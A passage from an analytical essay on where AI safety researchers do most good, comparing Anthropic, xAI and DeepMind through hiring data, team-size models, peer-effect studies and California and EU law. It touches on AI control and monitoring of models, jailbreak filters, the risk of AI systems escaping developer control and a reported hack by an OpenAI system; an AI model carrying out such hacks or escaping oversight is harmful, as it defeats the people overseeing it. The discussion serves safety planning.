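The MATS interviews offer a good explanation. The organisations lacked senior researchers who could supervise others, so they couldn't take on many promising juniors, however many applied. They looked instead for people who needed hardly any supervision, and there were few of those. Most applicants therefore had less experience than most vacancies required.

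Anthropic's hiring seems to have moved in the same direction. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior jobs had become a smaller share of its technical hiring and that managers were putting more weight on autonomy and judgement. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, that share fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and about a third of machine-learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. These figures are for all technical staff, and safety teams may differ.

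Skills and background can make a candidate scarce, as well as seniority. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) lists the people leaders in the field found hardest to hire: good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and Europeans who know about AI. It also reports that one to three years of relevant experience was often enough for roles outside technical research. A Mandarin speaker with two years in policy may therefore be harder to replace than a machine-learning researcher with six years of experience.

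How much is lost when someone turns down Anthropic varies a great deal from person to person. If an experienced researcher who can run a project alone declines, the next applicant may be much weaker, or the team may leave the place open. If the team does find someone equally experienced, it has probably taken that person from another organisation that will struggle to replace them. In the invented example, the threshold for this researcher is 58 or higher. If a recent graduate who only just got an offer declines, the next applicant is nearly as good. If the graduate accepts, there is a fair chance that the next applicant, or someone further down the chain, will find no safety job at all. The graduate's threshold could be as low as 8, which many other jobs would exceed.

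### The same test at a thinly staffed company

The candidate's alternative needs the same adjustment. Suppose it is a safety job at xAI, where the candidate would produce 80 units. That number is also invented, and it assumes that managers let the candidate do the work. *x* should include only what would be missing if the candidate didn't go, so the 80 has to be adjusted before it is compared with 58.

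If the xAI post would otherwise stay empty, all 80 units would be lost, so the candidate should choose xAI, which makes the total 22 units higher. But posts rarely stay empty permanently. If xAI would have filled the post after six months, the candidate gets full credit for those six months, and after that only for being better than the person xAI would have found. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* urges readers to be very careful about taking a job that nobody else will take, especially if they don't understand why. People might be avoiding it because of the city it is in, or because they heard bad things about it from the last person who held it.

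xAI might instead hire someone who is less worried about catastrophic risk. Plenty of capable engineers could build the abuse and spam filters it was recruiting for in early 2026 without ever having thought about AI-designed weapons. The difference would show up in work that the job description doesn't mention. An engineer who worries about such weapons might use a quiet week to check whether Grok can help someone make one, while another engineer improves the spam filter. Say that the less worried engineer would produce 30 units, and would otherwise have an ordinary software job that does nothing for safety. The candidate then adds only 50 by going to xAI. That is below 58, so the crowded team is now the better choice, even though the candidate would be just as productive at xAI as before.

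At Anthropic, the next applicant probably has much the same non-financial aims as the candidate, so the two differ mainly in skill. At a company that attracts few people who worry about catastrophic risk, the next applicant may be just as skilled but work on different problems.

Or the post might not exist without the candidate. Managers sometimes create a role for a particular person, or let someone already on the staff turn part of their job into safety work. Nobody else loses a place, so the full 80 counts, as it would on a team that hires everyone above its bar. But if xAI would approve only two safety posts no matter who applied, and both are filled, the candidate has no safety job there to compare with Anthropic's. They could join xAI only in some other role, such as building Grok, and would have to consider whether that work adds to the risk.

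There doesn't seem to be any public information about how many people apply for safety jobs at xAI. Three senior people left in December 2025 and a recruiting push followed, which suggests that the company really wanted to fill at least some of its posts in early 2026. How long those posts stayed open isn't known.

The arithmetic also leaves out any effect of the refusal on the company. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices decided it. In remarks at a 2024 conference, quoted by Fore, he said that a rival who hears this about five times gets sick of it and ends up with a team doing the same thing. Amodei has an obvious interest in telling this story, and the tactic can only work on a company that minds losing the candidate. But a candidate who turns down xAI because its safety team has three people may as well tell the hiring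 manager so.

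## Do later hires add less than earlier ones?

In the invented example, the candidate's work was worth 100 units on Anthropic's safety team and 80 at xAI. Someone who favours small teams would say the 100 is too high, because a large team has already taken on the most useful work, leaving less useful work for a newcomer. Someone who favours large teams would instead lower the 80, because a researcher with few colleagues gets less done. Who is right depends largely on how the parts of the work fit together.

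### A simple model of diminishing returns

Suppose the value of a safety team grows as the natural logarithm of the number of people on it. Going from two people to three then adds ln(3/2), or 0.41, while going from 199 to 200 adds ln(200/199), or 0.005. The third person therefore adds about 80 times as much as the 200th. Doubling a team always adds 0.69, so adding two people to a team of two is worth as much as adding a hundred to a team of a hundred.

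If people do the most useful jobs first, and the tenth job is worth a tenth as much as the first, the hundredth a hundredth as much, and so on, then each doubling of a team adds roughly the same value. Nobody seems to have measured whether safety work follows that pattern.

On the 2025 counts, xAI had four safety staff and Anthropic had 40 technical safety researchers. In this model, a fifth person at xAI would add 0.22, about nine times the 0.025 that a 41st would add at Anthropic. If Anthropic has closer to 170 people on a broad definition, the ratio is 38. These ratios are rough because the counts for the two companies don't cover quite the same jobs.

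They also make the strong assumptions that all researchers are equally able, that nothing matters except headcount, and that a given improvement in safety is worth the same at either company. If a failure of Claude would do nine times as much harm as a failure of Grok, because more people use Claude or because it can do more, the ninefold advantage disappears.

The model breaks down for very small teams. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a company's first safety hire would be infinitely valuable, which is absurd. Using ln(*n* + 1) for a team of *n* people fixes that, and the third person then adds 0.29. But the formula is still wrong for a team that is too small to function. Suppose three people spend all their time on urgent requests and only a fourth frees anyone to do planned work. The team's value stays at zero until the fourth person arrives, then jumps to ln 4, or 1.39. Unless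 a fourth person follows, the third adds nothing, which is less than the 200th adds on a huge team.

### Layers of defence

Companies often protect an AI model with several checks, each of which stops some of the failures that the others miss. This is the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, named for a stack of slices with holes in different places. A failure gets through only if every check misses it.

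Suppose 40% of attempts to get weapons instructions from a company's chatbot succeed. A filter that catches half of the successful attempts cuts the success rate to 20%, a drop of 20 percentage points. At a company whose existing checks hold the rate to 4%, the same filter cuts it to 2%, a drop of only two points. The same engineering work therefore makes ten times as much difference at the badly protected company.

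Returns may fall even faster than this. A second filter trained on the same examples as the first will probably miss many of the same attacks, so it will catch less than half of what reaches it.

The result changes if attackers can keep trying and need to succeed only once. Suppose someone makes 20 attempts, each with the same independent chance of success. The filter reduces the chance that at least one attempt works only from nearly 100% to 99% at the badly protected company, but from 56% to 33% at the well-protected one. So the layered model favours the badly protected company for harms that add up, such as abusive images, where blocking half of them halves the damage. The case for that company is less clear for a rare catastrophe that a persistent person is trying to cause, unless the company also limits how often people can try.

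### Tasks that all have to go right

Some work is worth little unless every part of it goes well. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models this kind of work. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction.

In Kremer's model, each task has a quality between 0 and 1, which is the share of the product's full value that survives that task. A worker who does a job perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product the other 5% has a quality of 0.95. The finished product's value is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together. Extra people can't make up for low quality, just as two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one.

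If a project's value is the product of the quality of its five tasks, the gain from improving one task depends on the quality of the other four. When the other four are each at 0.9, a new hire who raises the quality of one task by 0.05 adds 0.9⁴ × 0.05, or about 0.033, to the project's value. When they are each at 0.5, the same hire adds 0.5⁴ × 0.05, or about 0.003. The same improvement adds about ten times as much on the stronger team.

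Tasks that are done badly may be easier to improve, though. Suppose a team's five tasks all start at the same level and the hire halves one task's shortfall from 1. That task goes from 0.9 to 0.95 on the strong team and from 0.5 to 0.75 on the weak team. The product of the five levels then rises by 0.033 on the strong team and 0.016 on the weak team, so the strong team still gains more, but only about twice as much.

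Kremer shows that in such a market, the firms with the best workers bid the most for another good worker, so talented people end up together. Something like this may have helped gather strong safety researchers at Anthropic. In the model, this sorting is also the most efficient arrangement, but only because each firm bids according to the full value of what it produces. An AI company doesn't pay for all the harm its models might do to others, so a company with weak safety may offer less for a researcher than the public would want.

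### Which model fits which safety task?

Protection against misuse is mostly layered. A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its outputs and ban users who keep making such requests. Someone who wants help with a weapon has to get past all of these, so each is useful even if the others are poor.

Testing for dangerous capabilities is closer to the O-ring model. Somebody has to design a test that would reveal the danger, run it on the version the company is about to release, interpret the results correctly and get them to an executive who is willing to delay the release. Even an excellent test can't prevent a dangerous release if the results arrive a week later. Protecting a model from theft is similar, since a thief needs only one way in. The same is true of a lot of research, because a bug in the code can invalidate a clever experiment.

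Many jobs combine overlapping safeguards with steps that must all be done. A misuse filter is one safeguard among several, but it protects nobody until someone has gathered good examples, trained it and persuaded the product engineers to install it and leave it on. The safety teams at X that had trouble finding out whom to contact at xAI faced a gap of this kind, which a better filter would not have fixed.

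### Does every company need to be safe, or only one?

The O-ring model favours the strong team if the aim is to maximise the companies' combined output. That isn't obviously the right aim when a disaster at one company could hurt everyone.

Suppose two companies each avoid disaster only if two tasks go well. Of four researchers, two succeed 90% of the time and two succeed 50% of the time, independently of one another. The two stronger researchers can work at the same company or at different ones.

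| | Strong pair together | One strong researcher at each |
|---|---|---|
| First company avoids disaster | 81% | 45% |
| Second company avoids disaster | 25% | 45% |
| At least one avoids disaster | 86% | 70% |
| Both avoid disaster | 20% | 20% |

If the world needs at least one safe company, perhaps to develop methods that others can copy, the strong researchers should work together. If it needs both companies to be safe, where they work makes no difference, because the same four numbers get multiplied either way.

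Suppose the strong pair works together and a newcomer can raise one task by five percentage points. Helping the strong company raises the chance that at least one company is safe by 3.4 points, while helping the weak company raises it by only 0.5. But the chance that both are safe rises by 1.1 points if the newcomer helps the strong company and by 2.0 if they help the weak one. So two people who accept the O-ring model could still send the same candidate to different companies, because one worries about the worst company and the other hopes at least one will set a good example.

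### The debate over Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Much of this came up in the 2024 debate over *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*. Xu suspected that people were choosing Anthropic because its stronger safety culture made it more pleasant for the average safety researcher, rather than because they would add most there. This could draw in more people than would be ideal. That is a plausible reason to expect an imbalance, but Xu didn't try to estimate what the next researcher would add at either company. Xu was also concerned that Anthropic rented its computers, and that a supplier such as Amazon might one day keep them for its own models.

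One reply said the answer depends on whether safety at an AI company is more of an O-ring process or a Swiss cheese process. It added that people who believe in the O-ring version might be less excited about working at any of these companies. That makes sense if they expect every company to have at least one weak link.

The most direct argument against diminishing returns was that the returns to concentrating researchers in one place might compound. If many very good researchers work together, each has better colleagues to learn from and get feedback from. A newcomer then adds their own output plus a little to everyone else's. For example, someone who makes each of 50 colleagues 1% more productive adds half a person's output on top of their own. On a team of three, the same effect would be negligible. But few people influence 50 colleagues, and a busy senior researcher may have to spend time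 on each new arrival.

Another argument for Anthropic was that it gave each safety researcher more computing power, but this was only a guess. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a forum post, provides some second-hand support. Its author knows safety researchers at DeepMind and says they seem to find it harder to get resources. The post used an AI model to classify 86 blog posts from Anthropic, 59 from OpenAI and 233 DeepMind papers from their titles. Most of the differences between the companies were too uncertain to rank them with confidence, and publication counts don't measure how much computing power researchers had.

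Even if Anthropic provides more computing power per person on average, a candidate needs to know whether the total would grow when they joined. If 100 researchers share a fixed amount equally, the 101st gets almost as much as each of the others had before, but all of it comes out of their shares. On a team whose experiments are already waiting for computers, another researcher might mainly make the queue longer.

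The replies also disagreed about whether anyone could change DeepMind. Ray, the commenter who thought it was too far from a good safety culture, said that decision-making processes at companies are often "fake" because the company really follows its incentives, and that DeepMind had too many people and moving parts to fix. Ray wasn't satisfied with Anthropic either. To be persuaded that it was good enough, Ray wanted it to explain publicly why the problem is so hard and to plan, at least in some circumstances, to campaign for a government-enforced global shutdown of 20 years or more. Very few companies of any kind would pass that test. Ray hoped for "at least one" good company, which is the aim that favours concentration in the table above, but admitted it was hard to say exactly why one would be enough.

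Someone else thought most people overestimated Anthropic's lead. To them, DeepMind seemed to have thought more than Anthropic about international coordination, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had supported a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory that many countries run together. They conceded that Google ultimately controls DeepMind. Their impression was that Google had been neutral on SB 1047, a proposed California AI safety law, or opposed to it, whereas Anthropic eventually said the bill's benefits outweighed its costs.

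Xu thought the choice between the two companies probably mattered less than the choice between an AI company and a nonprofit or government institute. If AI caused a serious accident, the public might distrust people who had worked at these companies, much as environmentalists might distrust someone from an oil company. Someone replied that several people had left AI companies without trouble, including Beth Barnes, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before founding the testing organisation METR. Xu answered that safety staff didn't have this problem yet but might in the future.

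### Do strong colleagues make researchers more productive?

Good researchers tend to gather in the same places, so the members of a productive team might have done just as well elsewhere. To test whether colleagues make scientists more productive, economists have studied events that took colleagues away for reasons unrelated to their work.

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin (2010) studied 112 leading life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. They followed 5,267 of their coauthors and matched nearly all of them with similar scientists whose own star coauthor had not died. After a death, the coauthors' output, weighted by how often the journals they published in are cited, fell by about 8%. Their output excluding papers written with the star fell by about 5%. The decline took three or four years to show clearly, and there was no sign of recovery.

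Each star had 47 coauthors on average. If they were all average coauthors, a 5 to 8% fall in their output equaled the entire output of two to four of them. An exceptional safety researcher might therefore do more good through collaborators than through their own papers. Azoulay and colleagues doubted that the deaths of ordinary scientists would have similar effects, and coauthors of the most heavily cited stars did seem to lose more.

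Coauthors benefited from the star even if they worked elsewhere. Those at the star's own institution, about one in eight, fared no worse after the death than those at other institutions. Coauthors who worked on the most similar topics did fare worse, and the paper estimates their loss at about 12%. The comparison by location is imperfect because the star's institution might have given the survivors extra help, or they might have lost a powerful ally in disputes over laboratory space.

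*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) tested the effect of local colleagues more directly. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and "politically unreliable" scientists from German universities. Within two years it had removed 13 to 18% of the country's university physicists, chemists and mathematicians, including many of the best. Some departments lost more than half of their scholars, while others lost nobody (小野塚, 2012, *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果*, a Japanese summary of the study).

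Waldinger used records from all 33 German universities for 1925 to 1938 to compare scientists whose departments lost colleagues in the purge with scientists whose departments lost no one. If brilliant colleagues make a scientist more productive, output should have dropped among those who lost them. Waldinger found no evidence of a drop, even when counting only colleagues in the same specialism, such as theoretical physics. The purge could have affected the remaining scientists in other ways, such as through their funding, but Waldinger checked this and found it unlikely to explain the result.

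By contrast, Waldinger found in a 2009 version of the study that losing a coauthor of average quality cut a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. The loss had no effect on the output of scientists who had not published with the dismissed coauthor in the previous four years.

Local colleagues matter more to beginners. According to the abstract of another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, department quality was very important for PhD students, who didn't yet have a professional network outside their university. In the study of star scientists, the loss was larger for younger coauthors and fell to almost zero for those more than 25 years into their careers.

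Colleagues may matter at an AI company even if they didn't in the German departments. Professors in one department often work on separate projects, and the German scientists could keep up with collaborators elsewhere by letter. People on a company's safety team are more like coauthors, because they share code, unreleased models and confidential results that they usually can't share with friends at another company. A researcher who leaves a strong team for xAI could therefore lose close collaborators and have trouble replacing them. One who moves to a university or a nonprofit might keep working with much the same people.

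### What this means for exportable research

For research that everyone can use, the number in the logarithm should mostly be how many people anywhere are working on the problem, not the size of the employer's team. If 500 people are working on it, the next adds ln(501/500), or about 0.002, whether the job is at Anthropic or xAI. Diminishing returns are therefore a reason for the candidate to choose a neglected problem, but not a small company.

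The choice of employer then depends on research conditions, which usually favour a well-staffed company, especially for someone early in their career. An established researcher gains less from joining one, because collaborators matter more than office colleagues and may already be spread across several organisations. If Anthropic's researchers are short of computing power or of time to supervise newcomers, an established researcher might well do more at DeepMind or outside the companies. xAI seems unlikely to be the best place for this kind of work unless it offers unusual freedom and resources.

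### What this means for in-house safety work

For in-house work, the employer's own team size is the right number for judging how much another hire adds, and the case for joining a thinly staffed company is much stronger. It is strongest for someone who can build a missing layer of protection that works without much help from anyone else.

Worse colleagues alone probably wouldn't cancel the advantage of joining a thinly staffed company. Suppose a researcher who chooses xAI gives up five close collaborators, and each loss reduces their remaining output by 16.5%, as Waldinger found for an average coauthor in chemistry. They would still produce about 41% of their original output. This is a stretch, because neither study measured so large a loss, and German scientists who lost a better-than-average coauthor saw their output fall further. But output would fall by a factor of only about 2.5, while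 in the logarithmic model the fifth hire at xAI adds nine times as much as the 41st at Anthropic.

Weak links could cancel that advantage, though. In the five-task example, the same improvement was worth about a tenth as much where the other tasks stood at 0.5 as where they stood at 0.9, which is enough to offset a ninefold advantage. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why an engineer who can add a working filter to Grok shouldn't expect the same answer as an evaluator whose results depend on four other people.

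## What could a handful of safety staff achieve at an indifferent company?

Where leaders don't care much about safety, most of the links around a new hire are weak, and the hire has no authority to fix them. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris tried to work out what safety staff could still do at a company like that. His answer, in January 2025, was that a few people could do a lot of good if they asked for very little. Several readers thought this was too hopeful. One of them was Rohin Shah, who heads the team for AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.)

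### Ten people with no authority

The company Shlegeris imagined is in a hurry and bad at safety, though its leaders occasionally talk about the risks of very powerful AI. As at many startups, employees can mostly work on whatever they think is worthwhile. But the ten worried employees have little political capital, and they keep their jobs only as long as firing them would be more trouble than leaving them alone.

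Whatever they do therefore has to cost the company little and be easy for everybody else to work with. If a safeguard slows down another team, the company will remove it. The ten can make their own procedures as complicated as they like, provided nobody else has to deal with the complications.

Within those limits, their tasks are the same as at a responsible company. They can collect concrete evidence of danger, which might make the leaders more willing to act. They can also build safeguards, and they can do alignment research aimed at producing a model they would be as comfortable as possible relying on.

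Shlegeris concluded that "ten is much better than zero" and that ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from their company, though he was reasoning about an imagined company and didn't estimate by how much. His conclusion is plausible partly because the same work removes more risk where there was little protection before, as with the filter on a badly protected chatbot. Ten people at a careless company could therefore be worth having even if they fell far short of the standard he described for a very cautious developer, which is less than a 1% chance of its AI systems escaping its control in their first year of use.

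He also thought safety priorities should depend on the competition. If several companies are about equally advanced and some are careless, safety staff at a careless one should concentrate on preventing a disaster there and leave public research to people elsewhere, who can do it just as well. If one careless company is far ahead, the more responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize research the leader can adopt over safeguards for their own models. Safety staff at the careless company would still mainly do in-house work.

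### How much computing power would they get?

If the company has about 1,000 researchers, an equal share would give ten safety researchers 1% of its computing power. Shlegeris sometimes imagined 3%. The commenter who had persuaded him to raise his figure to that thought the ten could get more than an equal share because some of their requests, such as monitoring how staff use the company's models, would look reasonable from several points of view.

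Shah also started at 1% but lowered his guess to 0.3%. He reasoned that a safety team doesn't need enormous amounts of computing power, and that the company presumably finds its work less useful than other researchers' work, or they would be doing it too. Another commenter thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its long-term safety team, in a pledge it later dropped, and doubted that a careless company would devote so much to a subject it had no interest in.

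For a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, the three guesses come to $300 million, $100 million and $30 million. The lowest is still $3 million for each of the ten. Shah didn't think the number mattered much, because he believed people could do useful safety work with 0.3%. It may matter more whether the ten can get their share in the week before a release, when everyone else wants the computers too.

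### Can safety staff stay out of everyone's way?

Shah's biggest objection was that "approximately zero" useful safety measures avoid making other people's work harder. He counted even small burdens, such as having to bother people on other teams for information. Another commenter agreed, and said that people at these companies consider a system to be working even if it barely works, and that its builders have moved on. Anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that makes up for the risk of breaking it.

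Shlegeris replied that Shah was relying too heavily on experience at Google, which has more complicated systems than most companies. He imagined the ten working mostly on models the company uses internally, not on its public products. Shah then thought of an exception. The team could review internal use of the models after the fact, which would make some people's work harder but probably not by much, especially if the review also produced something the company wanted. Someone else suggested measures that improve the product, for example by catching jailbreaks. So it seems ten people could do at least a few things without the company objecting, though perhaps not many.

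Shah explained the difficulty at more length in December 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Google has to produce a single version of its Gemini model that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, such as following instructions, running fast, speaking many languages and being safe. A change that improves one of these can unexpectedly make others worse. Filters outside the model are easier to adjust, but they can't fix everything. Shah believes that Google DeepMind does care about safety but can make only a few safety changes at a time. He advises outsiders to treat an AI company as apathetic rather than hostile, and to show it exactly what to do and why this won't damage anything else it cares about.

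This is one man's account of his own employer, and he has an interest in describing it as well-meaning. It is still discouraging for anyone who plans to join a company whose leaders care less about safety. DeepMind has had a safety team for many years, and if its head finds safety changes this hard to make, they are unlikely to be easy at such a company. But some of the difficulty may be specific to Google, since a company with fewer products may have fewer requirements to satisfy.

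Shah also said in the interview that his group already knows plenty of useful things to do and is short of people who will do the obvious thing and get it into the product. If that is true across the industry, a handful of people at a thinly staffed company don't need original ideas to be useful, because many of the obvious things are presumably still undone there.

### Ten typical researchers or ten chosen ones?

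Shah doubted that ten AGI safety researchers picked at random would accomplish much. He thought ten very well-chosen researchers might, and that they could get closer to 1% of the computing power. Shlegeris agreed that at least some of them would need "serious hustle and political savvy", which he called atypical but not unheard of among people in AI safety.

This makes the original claim much narrower. An ordinary researcher can't conclude from the post that they would be useful at an indifferent company, unless somebody already there has the political skill they lack. But not all ten need that skill, because one person who gets on well with the head of engineering might get the other nine's work adopted.

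Another comment described three obstacles that even a skilful group might face. The company might stop its departments from sharing information, so the ten could no longer inspect risky projects themselves and would have to persuade someone on each project to do it for them. The company might also decide that people who worry about misaligned AI always cause trouble and stop hiring them. Or AI might automate so much of the work that a few trusted people could run the most important project in secret from everyone else.

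On the first of these, Shah replied that even when nobody deliberately blocks information, it flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people unless the organisation works at sharing it. He was willing to bet that more staff at Anthropic and OpenAI would agree with this than disagree. If he is right, a candidate would face some of the same trouble at a well-staffed company but have more colleagues to ask.

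A hiring ban is more worrying because the ten could cause it themselves. Each time they object to a release, they may make the company a little less likely to hire an eleventh. They could avoid this by never objecting, but then they would be less useful. Nobody in the discussion gave an example of a company with such a ban, and the commenter who raised the idea said only that it was plausible.

The ten may also have trouble collecting evidence of danger, the first of their tasks. One commenter pointed out that a very irresponsible company might forbid them to publish the evidence, or stop the research before it started. But the company might not believe research done elsewhere, and the commenter didn't know how to weigh these concerns against each other. Evidence that stays inside the company can still do some good if the people who decide on releases read it.

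### Should safety staff leave such a company?

One reader asked whether the post implied that fewer safety staff should quit in protest. Shlegeris replied that he had talked to many people who left leading AI companies because they thought their employer wasn't cautious enough. He said most of them found the place very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere, and weren't leaving in protest. He usually advises such people to stay if the company has very few safety staff, though this depends on their skills.

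He said that these arguments don't apply to Anthropic, because many people there would already try to put sensible safeguards in place, so one more adds much less. He added that working there might still make sense, especially for someone who considers it a good place to do research that other companies can use. He has advised people on this decision, and his view is close to the conclusion suggested by the arithmetic of diminishing returns.

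Others drew a more pessimistic lesson from the departures. Zac, a commenter, thought that only one or two safety staff had ever quit a leading company in protest, and that none of them had thought staying was viable. Someone else counted around six who had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Another reader argued that the people who quit knew their chances better than any outsider, so their leaving was a sign that safety work there wasn't succeeding.

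That inference is reasonable but not very strong. A researcher who wants to write papers may correctly decide that a company is hopeless for papers, but that is little evidence about whether someone else could have installed a filter there. One commenter on the post drew a similar distinction and thought staying was probably viable for someone willing to tolerate an unpleasant workplace and focus on implementing safeguards. People who stayed and quietly got something done are also less likely to have written about it.

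### From ten people to one

Someone who joins a thinly staffed company will rarely have nine safety colleagues. xAI had two to four safety staff in 2025, and a new hire at a company like that may be the only person responsible for a whole kind of risk. One person won't necessarily achieve a tenth of what ten could, because only some of the work can be done alone.

| Task | Can one person do it? | What it depends on |
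|---|---|---|
| Run standard tests for dangerous abilities | Yes | Getting the model early enough |
| Write the safety report | Yes | Honest answers from other teams |
| Adopt published safety methods | Often | An engineer who agrees to the change |
| Advise outside researchers | Yes | Permission to talk to them |
| Monitor the model's use at all hours | No | At least five people on shifts |
| Review the safety work independently | No | Somebody who didn't do the work |
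| Block a release | No | A manager with that authority, or a rule |

Standard tests are probably the easiest place to start, because other organisations have already designed many of them. One person can run them on a new model and compare the results with those of earlier models. Computing power shouldn't be an obstacle if that person gets roughly the share Shah guessed for each of the ten.

Time is scarcer. Suppose that testing a model and writing its safety report takes one person six weeks. Five releases a year would take 30 of that person's 46 or so working weeks, leaving 16 for everything else. Eight releases would take 48 weeks, which is more than one person has. A second person would then add more than the first, because nearly all of their time would be free for improving safety instead of just reporting on it.

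Some outsiders read such reports very closely. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Shah praised AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of AI companies' safety that Zach Stein-Perlman runs alone, in what Shah guessed was about half his time. Stein-Perlman goes through the companies' policies and test reports sentence by sentence to see what the companies did and didn't do. Shah hoped companies might one day compete for a good score, but he wasn't sure the scorecard was useful yet. Outsiders can do this work only if someone inside the company has accurately written down what it tested.

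One person can benefit most from other people's work by adopting published methods. Shah said the outside research most useful to DeepMind had been Redwood Research's work on AI control, which means limiting the damage an AI system could do even if it were trying to cause harm. DeepMind had always planned to monitor its models, but Redwood's work gave it a better way to judge how well the monitoring would work. A lone safety hire could use the same papers. They could also tell outside researchers, in general terms, which kinds of proposal the company would never accept, though confidentiality rules may make this difficult.

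One person can't monitor at all hours. A week has 168 hours, so keeping someone on duty throughout takes at least five people working 40 hours each, more than xAI's entire safety staff in 2025. Software can watch overnight and wake someone up, but one person can't be on call every night for a year.

People also can't review their own work independently, however honest they are. A lone hire could ask for an outside evaluator instead. Shah favours outside evaluators for all AI companies because they can learn about a company in detail without having its staff's biases. The company has to agree, and an indifferent one might if the evaluation takes little time or money and makes the next release look better.

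A new hire is unlikely to have the authority to block a release, and pressuring leaders may not be a good substitute. In *ryan greenblatt's shortform*, Greenblatt doubted that ordinary employees influence high-stakes decisions much by pressuring leaders, even at Anthropic, but thought that experimental evidence could change the leaders' views. Pressure presumably works even less well at a company whose leaders care less. A lone employee there would probably achieve more with one clear demonstration of a dangerous failure than with a year of objections.

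A rule can also block some launches. According to Shah, DeepMind tests for harms such as helping someone write a suicide note before every launch, and it won't launch a model whose results are bad enough. A lone hire who persuades managers to adopt a rule like this while no release is at stake doesn't have to argue for it again before each launch. The company can still change the rule, though. Shah pointed out that Anthropic's first safety policy contained many firm commitments and that later versions softened the wording. He thought this was an improvement, but a company could soften its rules for worse reasons.

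### Do legal duties give a small team leverage?

A company has a harder time dropping a rule that the law requires. The main American example is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains that certain developers of the most powerful models must publish a safety framework, post a report before they release a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents.

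At a company with three safety staff, one of them will often have to write all this, which gives that person a reason to request test results and a deadline that managers can't ignore. The legislative digest on CalMatters says that large developers must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" their framework. So if a manager wants to skip a test that the company promised in its framework, a safety hire can point out that skipping it may be illegal. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is very little to a company of this size, but its lawyers will probably still want to avoid a public case.

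But the company writes its own framework and can promise very little in it. Shah said Google is extremely careful about what it promises, and that critics called its first framework weak for this reason, though he found it more honest than its rivals'. A law that punishes broken promises gives every company a reason to be equally careful. A safety hire therefore has the most influence while the company is drafting its framework. Someone who arrives after the lawyers have approved a vague one has much less to hold the company to.

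SB 53 also gives safety staff some protection if they report a danger. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which would include most safety hires but not an ordinary engineer. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), large developers must let these employees report serious dangers anonymously within the company and update them monthly on the investigation. They must also notify these employees of their rights every year. Anonymity won't protect staff much in a team of three, though, because managers can easily guess who wrote the report.

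Critics think the protection is too narrow. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments limited who is eligible and weakened other safeguards. The law's definition of an incident is also narrow. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) found that it didn't apply when an OpenAI system carried out a hack. A safety hire who wanted to report something similar couldn't have relied on the law to make the company disclose it.

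California has since added to SB 53, but not in ways that help a small safety team much yet. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes the laws as of mid-November. One new law sets up government-approved auditors that companies may choose to use. A company that gets an audit can cite it if someone later sues over harm from its AI, which gives a safety hire an argument for audits that the company's lawyers might like. Another law will require auditors to register from 2029. No law sets a standard that a model must meet before release, so a safety hire couldn't use the law to stop a release.

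Stronger measures are possible. In September, Newsom told state agencies to draw up recommendations, due 16 November, on compulsory independent checks and on auditors who work inside AI companies. Such an auditor could provide the independent review that a lone employee can't. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, so a company can't escape these duties just by leaving California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

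The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

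xAI's signature is potentially useful to anyone who works on safety there. In that chapter, companies agree to give the people who manage the most serious risks adequate resources, including staff and computing power. A safety hire at xAI could quote this when asking for a colleague, whereas one at Meta would have to argue from the more general wording of the Act. The Commission's power to fine companies under these parts of the Act was due to start in August 2026, with a maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is a far more serious threat than California's.

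There is little sign so far that any of this has made a thinly staffed company hire more people. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, although the company had been a signatory for almost a year and SB 53 had been in force for five months. The European fines had not yet begun. Still, a candidate who expects the law to help them persuade the company should ask who wrote its last safety report and whether anything changed because of it.

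## What has happened to safety staff at xAI and Meta?

A few people at xAI have already held the kind of job a safety candidate might take there. In 2025 they helped produce the company's first official risk policy and its first model cards, which describe a model and the tests its makers ran on it. xAI fired one of them that September, and most of the others seem to have left by early 2026. Meta broke up a responsible-AI team in 2023 and has since hired well-known specialists for new teams, but outsiders know much less about what has happened to those hires.

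Much of the information about xAI comes from anonymous former employees or one side of a lawsuit. The company's own documents and Grok's public behaviour are easier to check.

### Warnings in 2025

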